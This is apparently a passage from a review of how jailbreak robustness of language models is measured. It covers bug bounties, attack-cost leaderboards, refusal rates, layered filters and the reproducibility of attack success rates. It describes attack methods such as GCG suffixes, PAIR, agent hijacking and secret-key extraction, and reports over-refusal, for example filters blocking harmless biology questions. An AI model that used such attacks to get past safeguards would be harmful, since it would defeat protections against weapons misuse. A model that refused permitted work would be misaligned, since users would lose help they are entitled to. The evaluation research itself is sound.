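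Testers who have no success in T hours can rule out success rates above about 3/T per hour at 95% confidence. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported more than 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, so similar testers should find one less than once every 330 hours. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 1 July, the US government had imposed export controls because of a jailbreak technique, and Anthropic had added a filter that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases. The technique may not have been universal, so it doesn't contradict the earlier claim, but a test that looks only for universal jailbreaks can miss other serious weaknesses.

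Definitions of a "universal" attack also differ. An attack that gets answers to six of eight questions is universal if the standard is a majority of questions, but not if it is all eight. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* requires success on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain, so this attack, at exactly three quarters, would just miss.

That leaderboard measures effort in dollars. FAR.AI's software combined known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts, and the researchers calculated what an attacker using it would pay to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every domain cost $58, and one limited to cyberattacks cost $24. Using the same software on every model makes the comparison fairer, but the prices are for an attacker with little expertise. For some models, expert help led to about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

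### What bounties measure

A bounty programme pays outsiders for successful attacks. Anthropic ran one to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). It invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions a single jailbreak worked on. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards.

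About 183 people took an active part. From usage logs and a survey, Sharma and colleagues estimated that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question and four answered the hardest, so the choice of questions strongly affects how robust a system appears.

No participant found a universal jailbreak in a combined 4,720 hours, so the 3/T rule puts the rate below one per 1,570 hours. But the 183 participants averaged only 26 hours each, which can't replace months of work by one expert who learns from every failure. The payment rule also mattered, because participants earned the full reward for a half-detailed answer and had no reason to look for a better one. According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading and produced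 answers that were less useful than their scores suggested.

They also excluded a report that had seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, because a software error had let some text through after the filter flagged it. Excluding it was reasonable in a test of the filter, but it would have counted in a test of the whole product, since a real attacker could have used the same error.

Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days. Four people did so in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. If the demonstration had ended after five days, it would have recorded no successes. Anthropic had also added cash prizes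 on the third day, which may have attracted more effort.

The two results are less different than they look. If universal jailbreaks turned up once per 3,700 hours on average, a 4,720-hour test would still find none about 28% of the time.

In some ways the public test was easier for attackers than real misuse would be. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic didn't update its filters during the week. The grader was a language model, and regrading would have changed 0.26% of the verdicts. Rando and colleagues point out that if a defence includes a filter that resembles the grader, both may miss the same harmful answers, and the defence then gets a nearly perfect score. In Anthropic's demonstration, Claude models served as both filter and grader.

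### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Some system cards report prompt injection success rates by number of attempts. For its jailbreak filters, Anthropic has published the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per query sent by testers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

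| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter followed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final version looks almost four times as robust as the previous generation, but the counts are small. If both had the same underlying rate, the final version would still account for at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests. Most queries are steps in a search, so the rate isn't the chance that an attempt succeeds. It also gives equal weight to queries from beginners and experts.

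In the bounty for the third system in the table, no jailbreak answered all eight questions in enough detail. Experts working outside the bounty nevertheless found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty's result reflected only what its participants could find.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one vulnerability, which wasn't universal. It took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest find against any other system in the table. This comparison is weak evidence, because the quickest of 13 finds will usually take less time than a single find, even if both systems are equally hard to break.

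A successful jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks on the previous generation reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. But this loss seems to shrink as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost about a third of its performance on average, while the most advanced jailbreaks caused practically no loss.

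Recent system cards give less detail about effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which is a narrower claim than finding no jailbreak. OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and that OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Robustness can therefore fall between versions even at a company that invests heavily in it.

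### The cost to users

A product that refuses every request has an ASR of zero. The filters in Anthropic's first bounty were also too strict, and would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, its refusal rate was only 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the same model without filters. But the bounty participants never attacked this version, so the bounty's 4,720 hours and the 0.38-point increase in refusals apply to different systems.

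Cunningham and colleagues compare their own 0.05% with that 0.38%, which suggests a sevenfold improvement. In their table, however, the previous generation, as they rebuilt it, has a refusal rate of 0.073%, so by that comparison refusals fell by about a third.

Over-refusal tests consist of harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones. Beyer and colleagues compare three of them:

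- XSTest contains clearly harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop. It is small, and its questions are short and repetitive.
- OR-Bench is larger, but a language model wrote its prompts and many are ambiguous. One asks for help writing an email that resembles a phishing attempt, in order to understand the warning signs.
- CoCoNot includes 1,306 prompts similar to those in XSTest. If a model refuses 2% of them, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.3% to 2.9%.

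Ambiguous prompts make comparisons unfair, because a refusal may be a mistake by one developer's standards and correct by another's. Beyer and colleagues therefore prefer prompts that are clearly harmless but likely to mislead a model. Such prompts can't settle how a product should treat a security researcher or a virologist, whose ordinary work looks like preparation for an attack.

Companies also decide what counts as a mistake. The Fable 5.1 card defines false positives as uses that the filter isn't intended to block. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless work to keep a safety margin, so those blocks don't count as false positives, even though they affect users with legitimate requests in the same way.

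General capability tests, such as MMLU, can show that safety training has damaged a model's knowledge, but they contain few requests that would trigger a filter. A product can therefore keep its full score and still be useless to a toxicologist. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters affected refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. When Fable 5 came out, even the question "What is protein?" triggered its filters, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

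### Attacks stopped against harmless requests blocked

A filter gives each request or answer a score and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Each filter has a curve that plots the share of attacks stopped against the share of harmless requests blocked at every threshold. One filter is better than another if it stops more attacks while blocking the same share of harmless requests.

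Cunningham and colleagues compared filters by setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, then running them on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. Combining a separate filter with a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values stopped more attacks than either alone. Companies have enough ordinary traffic to measure well how often a filter blocks harmless requests. The share of attacks stopped is less certain, since recorded attacks don't adapt to the new filter.

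We need to know both how often a filter blocks requests and how robust it is to tell whether it has improved or just become more lenient. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In November, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and described the safeguards as equally robust (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If they are equally robust, the filter has improved. The fall in blocks alone doesn't show this, because Anthropic could have achieved it just by raising the threshold for blocking.

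As in membership inference, even a very low false positive rate produces many false alarms when real cases are rare. Let π be the share of requests that are real attacks. With the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) now describing the filter,

share of blocked requests that are attacks = TPR × π / [TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)]

Suppose a product receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 (1 in 100,000) are attacks. A filter that blocks 95% of attacks and 0.05% of harmless requests would stop 950 attacks and block about 50,000 harmless requests. Fewer than 2% of the blocked requests would be attacks, so a company that banned every user after one block would mostly ban innocent people.

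Waiting for repeated blocks works much better for most users. If blocks are independent, a harmless user who sends 100 requests has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more blocks. But false alarms aren't spread evenly, and an average over all traffic doesn't show which users get most of them. If they all fell on the 1% of requests that concern biology, the false positive rate for those requests would be 5%, and a biologist who sent 100 of them would have an 88% chance of at least three blocks.

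### The dispute over progress

Laboratories argue that attacks on their products now take much more effort, and that several imperfect layers of defence can together provide good protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the aim as depending less on any single safeguard. If one layer fails, others may stop the harm, limit it or alert the company.

There is good evidence that adding layers of defence lowers the attack success rate (ASR). Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the bounty queries on different versions of their system. The ASR was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% with it. Adding a filter on requests lowered it to 2%, and adding another on answers lowered it to 0.5%. Layers help most when they miss different attacks. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same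 attacks.

Layers can also make up for a model that has become worse at refusing harmful requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its biology filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. The versions with all their safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused even without the filters.

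Monitoring adds protection that a single-response test can't measure. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filters. An attacker then has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. If the company bans the account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5% per account. The attacker then needs about 20 accounts on average, and the company can look for links between them.

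A dangerous project may also require many correct answers. In an illustrative model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the project has ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation overstates the protection, because real attackers can retry and may manage with partial answers. Still, a safeguard can be valuable without stopping every attack. AISI argues that delaying misuse gives society time to prepare before similar capabilities become cheap and widely available.

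Rando and colleagues accept that layered defences have protected users, but they regard the improvement in newer models as average-case progress. That description fits a falling ASR on a fixed list of attacks well, but it fits a rise in the time experts need to break a product less well, because experts actively look for the worst case. A rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours is evidence that the worst case became harder to find on one well-defended product. But the experts still found it, and neither their times nor an unclaimed bounty establishes a limit on what a better attacker could do.

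A stronger objection is that complex and opaque systems prevent rigorous adaptive tests. A tester who doesn't know which layer stopped an attack can't easily design the next attack, and may be banned before learning anything about the filters. Multiplying the rates at which attacks get past each layer also assumes that the layers fail independently, which may not hold when someone attacks them together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that US government testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless because of the product's other protections. By combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, the testers got past several protections about half the time.

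Companies can run adaptive tests themselves. In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attacks that tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. The improvement is large, but extracting hidden reasoning is a narrower problem than jailbreaking, and outsiders can't check how strong the attacks were.

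A company can keep its defences secret from the public and still let selected testers examine them. Sharma and colleagues told bounty participants how their system was built, and SecureBio could compare versions with and without particular layers. SecureBio found the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra only because OpenAI had switched off the filters that hid it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers without such an arrangement have no safe and reliable way even to report a jailbreak. Some weaknesses may therefore never reach the company or the public record.

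Access for governments is uncertain too. OpenAI describes its agreements with the US and British institutes as voluntary. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. AISI did test the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release in November.

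## Reproducing and comparing published results

Suppose a paper reports that an attack succeeds 80% of the time. Other researchers can rerun the original code on the same model, which shows whether the code produces that number. They can write their own version from the paper's description, which tests whether the description is complete. They can also run the attack on other models, which tests whether the conclusion applies beyond the original one. A result can pass one check and fail another. For example, code that contains an error may give 80% on every rerun, while a correct version written from the description gives a different number.

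### Settings that papers leave out

Papers often leave out details of how a chatbot was run. The chatbot's software wraps each user message in a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. It often adds a system message with general instructions, then splits the text into tokens. Whoever runs the model also decides whether to store each weight with 16 bits or round it to fewer to save memory.

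Beyer and colleagues measured the effect of individual settings by running GCG, the suffix attack, on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests. They counted a request as achieved if any prompt found during the search worked. Their reference set-up used Meta's recommended template, 16-bit weights and a strict filter that rejects token sequences no user could type. Each of the other rows changes one setting.

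| Change from the reference set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Default template from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models | 85% |
| Token filter from a widely used GCG program | 78% |
| Token filter that also allows non-ASCII characters, such as accented letters | 73% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The same attack on the same model succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time across the set-ups with a system message, any of which a careful researcher might choose. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since 77 successes out of 100 have a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 84%, but the drop to 47% is too large for that. With the same template, 8-bit weights lowered the success rate by six points. Beyer and colleagues report a drop of 14 points because they compare with the 85% set-up, which used a different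 template.

An even smaller detail had a larger effect on Llama 2 7B Chat, which starts every response with a whitespace token. If the program leaves this token out of the fixed opening that GCG tries to elicit, the search has to push the model away from a token it almost always produces. After 250 steps, the attack achieved 91% of the goals with the token and 63% without it. The mistake causes no error message, and the printed response doesn't reveal it because the software strips the token out. Someone who tested a defence with the faulty program could mistake the lower success rate for robustness.

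Other mistakes inflate the success rate. GCG works directly on tokens, but a chatbot's users can only type text, and some token sequences never result from typed text. For example, the end of the request and the start of the suffix may merge into one token. Older programs check only the suffix and miss such merges. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox from a group that includes Beyer, checks the whole conversation. It rejected 56.4% of 750,000 candidate prompts, compared with 54.7% for an older filter. The difference is small on average, but it affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filter were impossible to type.

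The toolbox's developers report that their corrections raised GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B by up to 28%. This gain probably comes from fixing the same whitespace error, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier result.

Researchers can get different results from the same experiment even if they fix the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. To save time, they usually run many prompts through a model at once, which can change the responses even under greedy decoding. With the standard software, Llama 3.1 8B's 256-token responses were the same in a batch as alone only 19% of the time. *AdversariaLLM*'s procedure raised this to 71%, although it made one of the six models tested less consistent. Some chat templates insert the current date, so the model receives a different prompt each day. Results can also vary between types of hardware.

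Researchers have no common standard for how long a response to generate before judging it, although length affects the success rate too.

A setting that everyone shares can still favour some models. HarmBench supplies openings that attacks try to make a model produce, and nearly all of them begin with the same affirmative phrase. Beyer and colleagues gave several models a harmless request and measured how likely each was to begin its answer with this phrase. The likelihood varied widely and was extremely low for several models with extra safety training. An attack that aims for this opening will work less well on those models, so the models may look more robust than they are. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, did fairly well against other attacks that used the same openings but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which depends on them less.

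### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI agents

Rebuilding an attack from its paper shows how much the details missing from the paper matter. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 jailbreaks. One agent turned the paper into a plan, another wrote the code, and a third compared the code with the plan. This took 28 minutes per attack on average. For 22 of the attacks, the agents could also read the original code. Fang and colleagues then ran each attack, matching the model, requests and judge in its paper as far as possible, and compared its success rate with the published one.

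The mean absolute gap between the rebuilt attacks' scores and the published ones was 5.7 percentage points. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20, and six of the 30 attacks were off by more than 10 points. The rebuilt attacks scored only 0.26 points higher on average, but this is a poor measure of accuracy because overshoots and shortfalls cancel out. In three cases, the gap printed in the paper doesn't match the two rates beside it, but correcting these raises the mean absolute gap only to 5.9 points.

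The procedure also raised the average. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, another agent looked for the cause and tried to repair it, and the researchers kept the repair unless it lowered the success rate. Attacks that overshot by more than 10 points got no such check. For the six attacks that went through this repair step, the average gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. By these figures, the average over all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points without the repairs. The largest overshoot, 20 points, came partly from a version that retried more effectively than the original, so the agents had built a somewhat stronger attack.

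Reproducing a paper's reported success rate also doesn't show that its judge was accurate. If the original judge counted empty answers as successes, a rebuilt attack scored by the same judge would reproduce the inflated rate. When the original judge was unavailable or impractical, Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge instead, including for three attacks that people had originally judged. A match in those cases could come from two errors that cancel out.

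Two attacks can have the same success rate but work differently, so Fang and colleagues also compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code on eight features, such as the prompts and the rule for when to stop. The rebuilt attacks scored between 12 and 16 out of 16, and none differed from the original in its basic mechanism. Fang and colleagues did not check most of the 30 attacks this way.

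To measure how much the original code helps, the researchers rebuilt five attacks both with and without it. The average success rate was 66.5% from the papers alone and 86.3% with the code. The papers had reported an average of 77.0%, so using the code brought the result only slightly closer, from 10.5 points below the published average to 9.3 points above it. One attack accounted for about half of the increase in success rate. The five attacks also aren't typical, because they include the two whose reproduced success rates most exceeded the published ones.

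A failed reproduction is weak evidence that the original result was wrong. When Fang and colleagues used a different language model for planning, one attack's success rate fell from 100% to 46%, even though the agents had the same paper and code.

### The same attacks on other models

Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and GPT-4o as the judge. One attack succeeded on every request to Qwen3 14B and 94% of those to GPT-5.1, but on none of those to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Half of the attacks never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, and the average success rate against it was 9%, but one attack succeeded 82% of the time. Each attack used the settings from its original paper, so an attack with a low success rate might still work if it were tuned to the new model.

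Which kind of attack worked better also seemed to depend on the model, but only because of two attacks. On GPT-4, attacks that adjust to the target's responses succeeded 72% of the time on average, compared with 45% for attacks that produce many candidates and keep the best. On GPT-5.1, the averages were 27% and 51%. The second group contained only five attacks, and two of them were variants of one method that succeeded at least 90% of the time on GPT-5.1. Without those two, the group's average would be about 24%, and the order would be the same as on GPT-4. A claim about a kind of attack therefore needs evidence from many different attacks as well as many models.

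### Problems in 72 security papers

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 peer-reviewed papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls. These included unclear model versions, test data that the model may have trained on, and claims about one model based on tests of another. Two reviewers assessed each paper. They found at least one pitfall in every paper, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers considered present or likely.

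The most common pitfall by far was failing to state the model version clearly. The reviewers found it throughout 53 papers and in parts of nine others, and none of the 62 discussed it. This omission, which makes a result hard to repeat but doesn't make it false, is in large part why no paper was free of pitfalls. Some pitfalls are also hard to avoid, since companies rarely disclose their training data. Agreement between reviewers was moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

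The study covers LLM security research in general, and nearly half of the papers use language models as tools, for example to find software flaws. Its figures do not estimate how many published attack success rates are wrong.

In four case studies, Evertz and colleagues showed how such pitfalls can change results. The case most relevant to attacks concerns model versions. They gave models a secret key and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. The attempts succeeded 4.6% of the time on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time on the January 2024 version. If a paper names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", readers can't tell which version was tested.

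Rounding the weights had equally irregular effects. With 4-bit weights, one distributor's copy of CodeLlama 7B leaked the key in 15% of attempts and another's in 58%. With 2-bit weights, both copies leaked it in nearly 70%, but Llama 2 7B showed no comparable rise. So a reader who doesn't know how the researchers rounded the weights can't correct for it.

The version of the model used as a judge also matters. In a test of hate speech detection, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 recognised 82% of the hateful posts, while a January 2024 version recognised 41%.

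The other three case studies concern language models used as tools:

- Evertz and colleagues added a fifth of the test data to the training data of a model that detects software flaws. This raised its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct, by 0.08 to 0.11. They also looked for signs that seven existing models had memorised one of these test sets, and found none.
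- About half of the flawed functions in three datasets were longer than 512 tokens, the most that some detectors can read, so a detector might never receive the part with the flaw.
- They trained a series of ten code-writing models, each on its predecessor's output. The code became increasingly improbable by the standards of the original model.

They present the results as illustrations, not as estimates of how large such effects usually are.

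### Closed models that change or disappear

Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but not of a closed one. Companies may update a closed model without announcing it, and they eventually withdraw old versions. Rando and colleagues point out that this prevents outsiders from confirming whether a behaviour persists from one version to the next.

Schwinn and colleagues give the example of the original GCG study from 2023. Its suffixes, found by attacking open-weight models, also worked on leading commercial models. Some of the companies soon updated their models, and the suffixes stopped working. Outsiders cannot tell whether those models became more robust or the companies just blocked that type of suffix. A commercial model used as the judge can also change, and the same saved responses may then get different verdicts.

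Repeating an attack on a commercial model means sending it hundreds of harmful requests, and the provider may suspend the account before the test ends. The requests sent by then may not represent the full list of test requests.

Schwinn and colleagues propose that companies give researchers access to fixed versions of their models for a guaranteed period. They also want academics to work more on open-weight models, though they acknowledge that these may always lag behind closed ones. Fixed versions would solve only part of the problem, because a product's filters and account monitoring can change even if the model doesn't.

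### Attack details withheld for safety

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports tests of eight open-weight models with 12 attacks. MLCommons deliberately withholds the attack prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks, but publishes each model's overall result, average results for each type of harm and attack, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates.

The main argument for withholding attacks is that publication makes misuse easier and can't be undone. This matters most for open-weight models, since the developer can't repair the copies people have downloaded. Developers can also train their models on published prompts, which raises scores without making the models more robust in general. MLCommons cites a finding that most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately.

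JailbreakBench takes the opposite position and requires anyone who submits an attack to publish its prompts. This lets other researchers find mistakes, which is hard when the attacks are secret. In the MLCommons results, for example, the attacks raised the average share of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. MLCommons suggests that these models may be robust, may have misunderstood the altered requests or may have recognised the style of a jailbreak. The judge may also have made mistakes. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without the prompts and responses.

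MLCommons keeps full records for authorised auditors and researchers, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. This is better than asking readers to trust the developers, although a member is not fully independent. Other tests use different compromises. SORRY-Bench restricts access to its dataset, JBDistill generates new prompts to replace old ones, and MLCommons's general safety benchmark has a public practice set and a private official one.

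These arguments apply to working attacks but are much weaker for the model version, the chat template and the number of bits per weight. Those details help other researchers repeat a test but are of little use to an attacker.

### Shared tools and reporting rules

If researchers used the same software, many accidental differences would disappear. *AdversariaLLM* provides 12 attacks, and its companion package provides 13 judges and warns users when their settings differ from those in earlier work. The toolbox also saves the model's responses and the exact tokens the model received at each step. With saved responses, other researchers can apply a better judge years later, even if the target model no longer exists, though they can't test new attacks on a model that is gone.

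Many researchers still write their own code for each new attack instead of using existing toolboxes. In the experience of Beyer and colleagues, the toolboxes are often inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn, and their general-purpose code can hide problems with individual models. Researchers also can't be sure that anyone will maintain a toolbox, because academic careers offer little reward for such work.

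Shared tools can also spread mistakes. Beyer and colleagues found faulty token filters in two widely used implementations, so many papers may contain the same error. *AdversariaLLM* concentrates on open-weight models and doesn't directly support defences added around a model, such as SmoothLLM. Agents like those in *Jailbreak Foundry* could reduce the work of adding new attacks to a common framework, but so far that system covers only text jailbreaks that don't need the model's weights.

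Schwinn and colleagues also want public leaderboards with standard tests. Rechecking defences takes far more resources for language models than it did for image classifiers, so they expect few researchers to do it, and flawed results may go uncorrected for longer. A leaderboard would spread the work, but it would have to accept new attacks as well as run a fixed one, as RobustBench does.

Beyer and colleagues want reviewers to reject papers that ignore good practice. They also want conferences to write rules for each subfield, because researchers are less likely to take general checklists seriously. As a counter-argument, they note that progress is possible even with flawed tests, since design changes that improved image classifiers on one dataset have often worked on others. Rules that require expensive experiments could therefore exclude small research groups without much benefit.

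This objection hardly applies to reporting, because it takes a few lines to list the details Evertz and colleagues ask for: the exact model version, the date of access, the number of bits per weight, the prompt format and the settings for generating text.

Schwinn and colleagues also want reviewers to discourage the use of attacks that have no open code. Strict enforcement would conflict with withholding dangerous attacks, but conferences could make an exception for authors who give reviewers confidential access to the code and the responses.
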